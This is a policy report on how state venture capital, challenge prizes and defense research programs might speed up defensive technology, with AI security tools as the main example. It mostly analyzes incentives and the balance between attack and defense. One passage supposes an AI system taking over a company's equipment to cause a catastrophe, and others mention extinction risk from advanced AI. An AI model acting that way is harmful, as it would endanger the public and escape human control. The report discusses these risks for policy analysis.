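# State venture capital as a tool for steering defensive AI technology

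## Defensive technology and the ways a state can pay for it

State venture capital is public money that a government uses to buy stakes in young companies, directly or through a fund it finances. The best-known case is In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm in Virginia that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up in 1999. Governments also pay for new technology by offering prizes to whoever does best on a published test, and their defense and intelligence agencies buy research by contract. The aim is usually better equipment for soldiers and spies, or a lead over rival states. But some philosophers and policy researchers have proposed using public research money to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protection comes before the danger, or at least soon after it.

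Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the proposal both attractive and awkward. Software that finds security flaws in a hospital's computer network helps staff repair them, but it also helps criminals break in. Government funding speeds up the development of such software, but whether that helps the hospital depends on who gets the software, how soon, and whether anybody at the hospital installs it.

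### Changing the order of arrival

The strategy is called differential technology development and originated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that bans on technology tend to be broken. If a technology promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban, and for a few technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast different technologies advance, and so perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom advised slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

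Bostrom called research neutral for security if it advances attack and defense equally. He made an exception for research by "countries we identify as responsible", which he counted as an advantage because it widens their lead over potential enemies. Every defense ministry regards its own country as responsible, so the exception would allow nearly any weapons program. To judge whether public money has favored defense, it is better to set the exception aside and ask what attackers and defenders each gained, whoever they are.

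Bostrom (2019) argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if people will build every feasible one in the end. Ideally, the protective technology comes before the destructive one. Failing that, a shorter gap between them is better, since other countermeasures or luck may carry people through it. Bostrom acknowledged that for some dangers, protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or destruction keeps the advantage even when both technologies are mature. In those cases, changing the order gives people more time but does not solve the problem.

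Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. Their precedent is clean energy, which governments promoted partly to curb the harm from fossil fuels. The approach requires that someone can foresee, or at least identify, what a technology will do, and that someone can change its timing. They find that both are "sometimes viable". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, renamed the approach and kept the claim similarly modest.

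Foresight is the harder condition to meet. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, gives a cautionary example in his own book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated the book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg does not conclude that foresight is hopeless, since a universal vaccine, for example, is fairly obviously protective. But he expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and indirect, and AI is among the most general of these.

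Delay is half of Bostrom's principle, and public investment cannot do much about that half. A fund can decline to back a dangerous technology, but it cannot stop others from backing it. What money can do is bring things forward. Sandbrink and colleagues describe three forms that a risk-reducing technology can take:

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a device that guards a nuclear weapon against unauthorized use and that came in during the 1960s.
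- A defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is. A vaccine protects people against a pathogen without changing what anyone can do with the pathogen in a laboratory.
- A substitute technology delivers the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The boundaries are not sharp. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive technology, though one could equally call them modifications to the car. The distinction matters little here, so this report uses "defensive technology" broadly to mean technology that protects people or systems against harm from another technology or from its users.

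Sandberg notes in a footnote that the armed forces resented permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Installation lagged many years behind the order, and somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. So for years the safety technology existed but provided rather little protection.

### Verification, dual use and the cost of attack

Verification technology lets one party check a claim about a system, such as what a program does or how a company trained an AI model. Without it, two states that agree not to train models above a certain size would each have to take the other's word that it is complying. Sandberg counts trustworthy verification methods among the safety technologies because they show whether people are complying with a limit. Bostrom includes tools that make secret weapons programs easier to detect in his list of things worth speeding up.

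"Dual use" can mean that a tool serves both military and civilian ends, or that it serves both attack and defense, and people confuse the two meanings. The software that finds flaws in the hospital's network is dual use in the second sense. *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) describes an example of the first. In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a mapping company whose software was supporting US troops in Iraq within weeks and later, under a new owner, became Google Earth. That the software had both military and civilian uses doesn't show whether it helps attackers more than defenders. A fund can therefore be very good at finding products that sell to both soldiers and civilians without improving defense against attacks.

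The offense-defense balance is the cost of doing harm relative to the cost of preventing it. If a break-in costs $10,000 to prepare and $100,000 to prevent, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. A tool that halves both costs doesn't change this ratio, but one that halves only the defender's cost lowers it to five to one.

### An investment fund: In-Q-Tel

In the late 1990s CIA officials saw that commercial software firms had moved ahead of the agency, which had little contact with them. Federal purchasing rules were part of the problem, because small companies often refused government work over the cost of complying, as Rick Yannuzzi explained in *In-Q-Tel* (2000). Yannuzzi belonged to the CIA team that designed the solution, an independent nonprofit corporation that the agency would fund under a five-year charter, outside the usual rules. The corporation would deal with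 young companies on terms they already understood.

In-Q-Tel's work begins with a list of the CIA's needs. A small CIA office, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, surveys users across the agency, ranks their problems, and removes the secret parts so that outsiders can read the list. *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) describes the resulting "problem set" as a list of broad areas of interest. In the fund's first years, it covered information security, using the internet, linking old and new computer systems, and extracting knowledge from data. The list therefore included protecting the agency's own networks from the start, along with tools for gathering and analyzing intelligence.

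The fund then looks for companies. In its early years, it received about 600 business plans annually and backed roughly ten companies, according to Molzahn. Jeffrey Smith, a lawyer who presented the fund to the US National Academies, reported in *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (2014) that it had evaluated 13,500 business plans to date and made 225 investments, or one for every sixty plans. According to German, staff also search newspapers and blogs for promising firms and call them, and they now look into around 1,000 companies a year. The technical examination is severe, and one chief executive remembered "a bunch of PhDs sitting in my office for two or three months".

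If a company passes, In-Q-Tel (now called IQT) makes a deal, and its charter does not require the CIA's approval. The firm lists two kinds of deal. A technology development agreement runs from $500,000 to $3 million and pays the company to adapt its product to the needs of national security agencies. An equity-only investment, typically $250,000 to $500,000, lets the fund follow a technology that may prove useful later. In both cases, In-Q-Tel receives a small stake and the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. In its slides for investors, In-Q-Tel (2024) calls itself a "non-controlling investor" that invests alongside private venture firms.

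Adaptation can be very practical. Altaeros, one of the fund's companies, built an uncrewed blimp that carries a communications antenna. At a demonstration for a government agency, the blimp tore apart in the air. According to German, the agency suggested that the company buy stronger fabric from one of the military's existing suppliers, and the next version held. A private investor could have paid for the repair but would probably not have known which supplier to contact.

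The last step is a test inside the agency, where the model has had most of its trouble. Molzahn describes a separate CIA fund that pays for pilot projects of 12 to 18 months, so that a department can try a product without spending its own budget. If the pilot succeeds, the agency must still sign a new contract to buy the product. Up to six review boards had to approve any hardware or software before it went into a CIA system. An outside panel that examined In-Q-Tel for Congress in 2001 traced most of the problems it found to the government's side, and few to In-Q-Tel's dealings with companies. Yannuzzi had predicted that acceptance by the agency's own departments would be the most important measure of success and probably the hardest to achieve.

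The handover is still a concern. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced an agreement under which In-Q-Tel scouts and vets companies while the department finds "transition sponsors", offices willing to adopt the product. The aim is to get prototypes into battlefield evaluations within 12 months, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). The agreement covers six technology areas, including applied AI and hypersonics.

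A state that invests in this way has the most control at the beginning. It writes the list of problems, where it can ask for defensive technology, and through the fund it chooses companies and pays for particular changes to their products. After that, its control declines quickly. Smith put private venture money at $11 for every dollar of In-Q-Tel's, and by 2025 the fund's own figure was around $40. An investor that supplies one dollar in twelve, or one in forty-one, does not run the company. Under the original charter, inventors could keep title to their inventions, and the government received a non-exclusive license for its own purposes. The fund also looks for companies with customers outside government, so wide sale is part of the design. That is good for a product that only protects, because hospitals can buy it too, but more worrying for a product that serves both attack and defense,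 because attackers may be among the buyers.

The state cannot keep the company in business either. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, has pointed out that if a firm with good technology fails in the market, the CIA may be left with a product that nobody maintains.

### A challenge prize

In a challenge prize, the sponsor pays entrants after they have done the work. It publishes a test, a scoring rule and the prize amount, then pays whoever scores best, or everyone who passes a set mark. If all the entrants fail, the sponsor keeps the prize money, though it has still paid to run the contest. The sponsor also does not need to guess at the outset which team or method is promising, as an investment fund does. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, used a prize in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for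 software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help.

The sponsor of a contest steers the technology mainly through the scoring rule. Suppose a contest gives one point for each flaw a program finds and five more for each repair that closes the flaw without breaking anything else. A team that finds 40 flaws and repairs none scores 40. A team that finds 15 and repairs ten scores 15 plus 50, or 65, and wins. Without the points for repairs, the first team would win 40 to 15, and the sponsor would have paid for a better tool for breaking into systems.

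The sponsor of a competition decides what counts as winning. It can also use the conditions of entry to control some of what happens to the winning work, such as by requiring teams to publish it, though attackers can then read it too. It does not control whether anyone installs the winning tool. Entrants work for the score, so if the test ignores the cost of upkeep or the labor of fitting the tool into an old computer system, they have little reason to spend time on either, even though these determine whether a defender can use the tool at all.

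Prizes also suit some problems better than others, because the sponsor must be able to define success in advance and measure it cheaply and fairly. A sponsor can plant known flaws in a program and count how many each team repairs, but a goal like "make the power grid safer" is too vague to judge entries against.

### A defense research program

A defense research program is a fixed-term set of research contracts with stated goals, run by a defense or intelligence agency. A program manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for a few years, picks a problem, writes the goals, invites proposals, and chooses several teams from universities and companies. Unlike the entrants in a prize contest, the teams receive money while they work.

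To keep some control over the teams, the manager divides the program into phases with milestones. A milestone is a result that a team must reach by a set date. For example, the detector must catch nine forgeries in ten, with no more than one false alarm in a hundred. Teams that miss a milestone may lose their contracts, and the manager can shift the money to teams that did better. The funding stops when the term ends. After that, the technology depends on a transition partner, which is a military service, civilian agency or company that has agreed to use the results regularly and pay for them out of its own budget.

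DARPA's Safe Genes program, which Sandberg cites, shows that such a program can aim directly at protection. It funded research on how to control, reverse and block gene editing, and how to clean up after a release of modified organisms. Companies were unlikely to offer investors a finished product of that kind, and a prize would have been hard to define because nobody knew beforehand what a solution would look like.

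Of the three instruments, the research program gives the state the most say over the content of the work. The manager can set the question, change it halfway, fund several answers at once, and limit by contract what the teams may publish, but cannot withdraw an idea once it is published. The program is weakest at the end of the term, because the agency that runs the research does not control the budgets of the offices that buy equipment. A transition partner that was eager in the first year may have a new director and other priorities by the fourth.

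### Counting the months

To judge whether one of these instruments helped defense, one has to compare what happened with what attackers and defenders would each have done without the public money. Showing that the technology works and that many people use it is not enough.

A simple measure does this. Let D be the number of months by which the program brings forward defenders' use of a technology, and let A be the number of months by which it brings forward attackers' use. Both count from the dates in a world without the program. The net effect is then

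net effect = D − A

and the program has favored defense only if the result is above zero. Research that speeds up both sides by the same amount scores zero, which matches Bostrom's verdict of "neutral", without the exception for responsible countries.

Suppose that without the program, attackers would start using a certain tool in month 30 and defenders in month 36. With the program, defenders could start in month 24, which is 12 months sooner. But the research is public and some of it helps attackers, who now start in month 21, nine months sooner. The net effect is the change in the gap between the two, a gain of 12 − 9 = 3 months for defenders. They still trail attackers, but by three months instead of six.

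The result changes if the tool arrives as a research prototype, without a manual or a company to support it, and defenders take six months longer to install it than they would an ordinary commercial product. They start using it in month 30 instead of month 24, so D falls from 12 to six. Attackers have no review boards to satisfy, so A stays at nine. The net effect is 6 − 9, a loss of three months. The research succeeds technically just as before, but defenders end up nine months behind attackers, compared with six months if the state had done nothing.

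Installation time that would have been the same in either world cancels out. Only the extra delay counts.

The measure is crude in some respects. It treats every month alike, although a month in which attackers can reach a power grid is worse than one in which they can reach a recipe website. It also treats defenders as a single group, although a large bank may install a tool in a week and a small clinic may never install it. For some technologies, such as seat belts, A is close to zero because an attacker gains little from them. Applying the measure to verification technology requires deciding who the two sides are. The natural reading is that defenders are people who want to check a claim, and attackers are people who would study the checking tool to get past it.

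The greater difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the program. Economists call the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money its additionality, and they can only estimate it, for example by comparing companies that received funding with similar ones that did not. Programs' own published figures seldom help much. In-Q-Tel counts what its staff call "pilots and adoptions", and by Smith's figures the intelligence agencies had piloted products from more than 70% of its companies by 2014. That is a respectable number for a fund whose products the CIA might have ignored. But it does not show when the agencies would have found those products on their own, and it does not account for attackers.

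## The case that public investment can put defense ahead

The people who want public money to favor defense have different reasons for wanting it. Bostrom, Sandbrink and Sandberg are academics who worry about catastrophes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, worries about catastrophes too, and also about governments. Michael Brown, who used to run a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, worries mainly about China. None of them makes the whole case alone, but their arguments combine into one with four premises:

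1. Markets supply too little defensive technology, because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it.
2. The order in which technologies arrive is partly a matter of chance, and people can change it.
3. People can recognize defensive technologies early enough to favor them.
4. Public money can do what private money will not: wait longer for a return, vouch for an unknown company, or buy a product before anyone else does.

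The argument holds only if all four are true. If markets already supplied enough protection, for example, a public fund would only pay for work that would have been done anyway.

### Defensive acceleration

The popular version of the position comes from *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology through free markets. Buterin agreed that delay is very costly but denied that the pursuit of profit would lead to the right technologies. He proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make protection easier and preferring those that work without a powerful central authority.

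His reasons are partly political. He argues that small, free communities can survive where defense is easy, and he credits Switzerland's mountains with some of its liberty. In *d/acc* (2025), he adds that when attack is easy, someone eventually poses as everyone's protector and stays in charge. He applies the idea to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. Reasonable people usually agree on who the attacker is in computer security but often disagree in disputes over misinformation, so a government that funded "information defense" would have to decide for itself who counts as an attacker.

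Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. That emphasis makes him an awkward ally for a fund financed by the CIA. He thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules. He wants public funding for defense but would prefer that no single party control it.

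### Protection for people who did not pay

Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose 10,000 companies rely on the same free piece of software, and closing a flaw in it would cost $1 million and save each company $500, or $5 million in total. No company would gain by paying for the repair alone, and each would rather another company paid. A vaccine is a milder case. The buyer gets some of the protection, so a market exists, but it is smaller than the full benefit would justify.

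Nielsen (2024) accordingly describes the task as aligning the institutions of a liberal society, markets included, with differential technology development.

One objection is that markets already sell a great deal of defense. Brown was once chief executive of Symantec, which sold security software. Dourado (2024) points out in *The political economy of d/acc* that private parties have provided many public goods in the past. So markets don't necessarily undersupply defense, and a fund would have to show case by case that they do.

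Buterin's experience with private funding suggests which projects it misses. He advised a grants program that used quadratic funding, a matching scheme in which the number of donors counts for more than the size of their gifts. Applications that many people saw did well, while obscure components that other software depended on received nothing. He also concedes the common criticisms that governments have used public-goods funding to excuse heavy-handed planning and that the money tends to go to insiders and to whatever sounds good. His latest remedy is to ask jurors narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and to let competing AI models make the comparisons the jurors have no time for. The models that best match the jurors' answers then determine the payments.

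Even if the premise is true, it is a better argument for grants, prizes and research contracts than for buying shares. An investor needs a company that can charge for its product, which is impossible with a pure public good. Shares suit companies that have paying customers but whose products also protect people who don't pay. Buterin himself, writing about brain-computer interfaces, would rather see an open-source movement in the lead than "closed and proprietary corporations and venture capital funds".

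### Timing instead of prohibition

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) presents a companion to Bostrom's work on the order of technologies, the technology completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular machines, and it does not imply that anyone will use them. On this view, research funding can bring some capabilities sooner, but people will eventually reach the neglected ones too, either by an indirect route or once general progress has made them achievable with very little effort.

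Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as other research continues. A permanent worldwide ban would have that second result, but Sandberg found no watertight ban in his survey of past attempts. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible plants, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. For example, few people wanted the blinding laser weapons that a United Nations protocol prohibited in 1995. US export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy, and AI security tools are also code.

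If the conjecture is roughly right, a ban changes when a dangerous capability arrives, and funding can change when the protection against it does. Suppose the danger comes five years before the protection, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in the gap is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If public money shortens the gap to two years, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, even though the same technologies arrive in the end.

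The order in which technologies arrive may not be fixed, since Sandberg thinks history contains a good deal of luck. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. The workshops of his day could probably have built most of one of his machines, but engineers only did so in 1991. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

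Some technologies must be developed in a fixed order, however. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody made clear glass. Defenses often depend on threats in the same way, since it is hard to test a defense against an attack nobody has seen. Inventors also sometimes reach the same idea at about the same time because its preconditions have just been met. Sandberg accepts the point about preconditions but replies that many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other. His best example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption now in use, and researchers began designing replacements before anyone had built such a machine. Sandbrink and colleagues add that steering can still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies.

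Buterin found the objection about speed most compelling. Some AI safety researchers told him that AI as capable as people might be three years away, and superintelligence another three. They argued that this schedule leaves no time to build good defenses, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin largely accepted this. He proposed legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He considers both stopgaps that give defensive technology time to develop. He now thinks funding defense may not be enough without some means of delay, which an investment fund cannot provide.

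### Recognizing defense in advance

Inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim said it would make war impossible. People can also misjudge protective technology. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on Sandbrink's paper, mentions large cars that shift risk onto people in smaller ones and flood barriers that worsen erosion on neighbors' land.

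Sandberg replies that some cases are easier to predict than others. Sometimes the danger follows from a defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be more destructive than a conventional one because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Sometimes a technology improves in small steps, so people can extrapolate from earlier versions. He thought people could foresee, for instance, that larger language models would enable new kinds of scams. Sometimes a technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects and respond, as they did with cars.

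Buterin replies instead that people disagree about whether heavy taxes reduce or increase freedom, but they don't give up on the idea of freedom. In his view, unclear cases at the edges are no reason to abandon the distinction between offense and defense either. This is a fair point about edge cases, but software that finds security flaws is dual use and close to the center of what a public fund would want to buy for AI defense.

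Sandberg also argues for having many funders, because a worthwhile project may need only one backer. Suppose ten funders judge independently and each has a 20% chance of recognizing a good defensive project. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But having more funders also makes it more likely that one will back a harmful project. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Sandberg and Bostrom call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The funders will therefore need some way to compare their judgments of projects that might be harmful.

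### Waiting, vouching and buying first

The officials' favorite precedent is the computer chip. In the podcast accompanying the Institute for Security and Technology's *Why Venture Capital is Indispensable for U.S. Industrial Strategy* (2024), Brown recalls that the US government was the chip industry's first customer. At one point, most chips went to the Apollo moon program, and the Defense Department used the rest to shrink nuclear warheads. He says American venture capital began as a way to finance chip companies.

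Brown directed the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, before he became a venture investor. He complains that private money follows the return on capital and is as likely to produce a dating app as a new battery chemistry. Businesses now pay for two-thirds to three-quarters of American research and development. By his figures, spending on long-term research has fallen from 2% of the economy in the 1960s to 0.6%.

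A state can wait longer than private investors will for a technology to pay off. It can also place an early order, which gives a young company revenue and a reason to expand production. Its backing can reassure private investors, who may be unable to judge a piece of security software but can see that In-Q-Tel examined the company and invested. Economists call this the certification effect. Private money has followed In-Q-Tel's, which is consistent with this effect, but it would also have followed if the fund had picked companies that were already attractive. Telling the two explanations apart requires statistical evidence.

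The state may also be a poor customer. Brown says that the Pentagon needs three years to plan a dollar of spending and then divides its budget into thousands of separate lines. A young company can run out of cash while it waits. He proposes reforming the budget process and giving venture investors better reasons to back the technologies the country needs.

That might well make the government a better customer, but nothing in the argument favors defense over offense. The chip industry's first customers wanted chips for moon missions and nuclear-capable missiles. Brown wants a lead over China, and better weapons would serve that goal as much as better protection would. His precedent shows that government orders can help create an industry, but what that industry does for defenders depends on what the government orders.

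### The clean-energy precedent

Nearly everyone who makes this case cites solar power, and it is a good example. Buterin writes that the improvement in solar panels was not inevitable. Decades of concern about the climate motivated engineers to work on them, and companies and governments to fund the research. Sandberg prefers this example to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

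Solar panels became cheap through an experience curve. Each time the total number of panels ever shipped doubles, the price falls by about 20%. After n doublings the price is

P = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ

where P₀ is the starting price. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in volume, bring the price down to about 11% of where it began. Lower prices attract more buyers, whose orders produce the next doubling. Somebody has to buy the early, expensive panels to start the process, and public support can do that.

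Research money was only part of this support. Grubb, Poncia and Pasqualino credit a wide range of policies, many of them outside research and development, with accelerating energy innovation. The European Commission (2022) treats research funding as a complement to policies that create demand, such as carbon prices and clean-technology standards. Demand alone is not enough either. The Hamilton Project (2019), an economic policy group, published a proposal for public research on needs such as energy storage, which private companies struggle to meet even when carbon has a price.

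State venture capital belongs on the research side of this pairing because it helps a company make a product but does not ensure that anyone will buy it. Another of Buterin's liability proposals may be the closest equivalent to a carbon price for computer security. It would make a company liable if an AI system took over its equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give hospitals and power companies a strong financial reason to install defenses. Buterin's other environmental success, the recovery of the ozone layer, also owes much to an international agreement to phase out the chemicals responsible.

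Solar power had further advantages. Sandberg lists conditions under which a technical fix for a social problem tends to work: the technology acts directly on the cause, people can agree on how to measure success, and research improves an existing standard technical core. Solar panels meet all of them. They also substitute for other sources of electricity, so they are useful to the buyer whether or not anyone else cares about the climate. A purely defensive product has no visible benefit for its buyer unless there is an attack.

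The largest difference from solar panels is that attackers adapt to defenses. Coal companies can lobby against solar panels, but they cannot make last year's panels stop working. A criminal can buy a malware detector and revise an attack until the detector misses it, and has more reason to do so as more people use the detector. Suppose a detector costs $100 and stops 90 attacks. After sales double, its price falls by 20% to $80, just as with solar panels, but attackers have studied it and it now stops only 60. The cost per attack stopped has risen from $1.11 to $1.33.

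Rival states may also respond to better safety methods by taking more risks, which offsets some of the gain. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models a race between states to deploy a risky technology.

The comparison with solar power is more convincing when attackers have little room to adapt. They need a mathematical discovery to get past quantum-safe encryption. Air filters in schools can remove airborne particles even if no one has identified the virus, and they become cheaper as factories make more of them. The comparison is weaker for detectors, because attackers decide what the next attack will look like.

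## The case against: dual use, slow adoption and faster science for all

Critics raise three objections to steering, and they would not agree with each other. Some think a public fund cannot favor defense, because attackers will use whatever it pays for. Others think useful protection already exists but organizations fail to install it. Still others argue that faster science protects people by itself, so nobody needs to choose its direction.

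### One tool, two uses

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that nobody could hold back harmful technology while keeping the useful kind, because one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Clancy (2024) quotes the passage in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Von Neumann had watched governments try to keep military science apart from open science, and he thought such a separation lasted perhaps half a decade.

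Corsi, Kilian and Mallah treat advanced AI as mostly neutral between attack and defense in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Software that recognizes unusual patterns can help defenders spot an intruder on a network, or help the intruder avoid detection. They add that offensive uses are often easier to build and deploy, because an attacker needs only one existing weakness while defenders must coordinate across many systems.

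Governments also want both the offensive and defensive uses. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), it knew for years how to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows and did not tell Microsoft. It warned the company only after hackers got hold of the method. Microsoft released a fix, but two months later the WannaCry attack, which investigators attributed to North Korea, hit hundreds of thousands of computers that still lacked the fix and caused more than $4 billion in damage. A government that pays for flaw-finding software may likewise prefer to keep some of the flaws secret. In-Q-Tel's list of needs has always covered gathering intelligence as well as protecting networks.

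The best reply is that half a decade is a long time. Clancy points out that a few years in which protection is ahead could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world. A neutral technology can also have good or bad effects, which Corsi and colleagues themselves trace to how people develop, release and control it. Releasing a tool to hospitals a year before general sale, for example, has a different net effect from posting it online for anyone to download. This point about release answers von Neumann better than it answers the NSA example, because a government that wants both uses has little reason to insist on a restricted release.

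### Finding out too late

Even a government that wanted to fund only defensive technology would have to recognize it in time. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase that Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of leaded gasoline. Today those harms are well known, but cities are built around cars.

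Dual use is a dilemma for a public fund mainly because the fund must invest before anyone has seen how customers or criminals will use a young company's product. If the product turns out to help attackers more than defenders, the fund can stop financing the company but cannot recall the software.

The historical record is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks rather well. Often the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, just as a new engine's exhaust follows the same chemistry as an old one's. In other cases, such as nuclear power and aviation, a failure would clearly be terrible, so operators built several layers of backup into the equipment.

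Collingridge's remedies included keeping several options open, choosing technologies that people can correct later, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A fund that makes many small investments in stages already follows some of this advice. A vaccine factory or an air filter also works in a familiar way, so a funder can judge it early.

The same article lists broad, loosely defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI is one. Sandbrink and colleagues made foresight a condition of their strategy, and the dilemma gives a reason to expect that AI will often fail to meet that condition. This weakens the case for funding "AI for defense" in general more than the case for funding narrow defensive products.

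### A defense for every danger

Barnett and Scher (2025) challenge defensive acceleration in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless governments restrict it. They accept that AI could produce good defenses in some fields, but argue that unrestricted AI development would be safe only if defense stayed ahead in every dangerous field at once, even as weapons improved. They doubt that defense can do this, and their main example is biological weapons, which look much easier to build than to stop.

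The arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose there are five dangerous fields, and defense has an independent 90% chance of holding in each. The chance that it holds in all five is 0.9⁵, about 59%. If the chance in biology is only 50%, that falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.5, about 33%.

But money for the weakest field could be very valuable, because by the same calculation, raising biology from 50% to 90% brings the total from 33% back to 59%. Barnett and Scher have shown that relying on defense alone would be reckless, but not that defense is useless. They concede that strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technology would improve the odds.

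Some people who reject defensive acceleration as a plan would rather have an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. A halt would depend on verification technology, which a public fund could pay for, so even they have a use for part of what the fund would buy.

### When both sides spend more

The dual-use objection holds only if a tool available to both sides leaves the balance between attack and defense unchanged or tips it toward attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the effect depends on how much the two sides already spend.

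Their model of software flaws is simple. A program contains N flaws. The attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. As long as neither side has the effort to find everything, the expected number of useful flaws is

S = A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender each find ten of a program's 100 flaws, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker has 10 × 90/100 = 9 to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker again has nine, because the defender has fixed nearly all the flaws. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

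They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An army that can defend only half its border leaves a gap for the invader to go through. With twice the troops, it can cover the whole border, which makes its defense much more than twice as good.

The pattern isn't universal. Suppose a warship's interceptors each destroy an incoming missile 80% of the time, and every missile that gets past them hits. With ten missiles against ten interceptors, two missiles hit on average. With 100 against 100, 20 do. More spending on both sides helps the attacker here, because interceptors miss and eventually get in each other's way, so the defender never covers every path.

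A program that helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws can help or hurt defenders overall. In software with 100 flaws, raising the number each side finds from 50 to 90 helps defenders, even if attackers use the tool just as much. Raising it from 10 to 30 hurts them, because the number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss rises from 9 to 21 if the two sides search independently. A small, cautious program may therefore do more harm than a large one. Nobody knows how many flaws a large piece of software contains, so a funder cannot easily tell whether its program will help or hurt defenders.

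The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender. New code favors the attacker, because defenders must find flaws faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated flaw-finding would clearly favor defense if it could ever do that, but they called its short-term effect ambiguous.

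### Protection that nobody installs

The model also assumes that a flaw is closed once the defender finds it, and this assumption matters most for public funding. In practice, somebody has to write a fix, and then thousands of organizations have to install it.

Let f be the share of discovered flaws that defenders actually close. The formula becomes

S = A × (N − f × D) / N

If defenders close half of the flaws they find (f = 0.5), the attacker has 9.5 useful flaws when both sides find ten, 37.5 when both find 50, and 49.5 when both find 90. Unless defenders close more than half of what they find, better tools for both sides always help the attacker.

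Murphy and Stone argue that many organizations are in roughly this position. They distinguish "leading-edge" organizations, such as Google, which spend heavily on security and can change their systems quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software, have few or no security staff, and put off installing security updates. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone argue that whether AI favors attack or defense in principle hardly matters to a trailing-edge organization, because it will not adopt the defensive tools.

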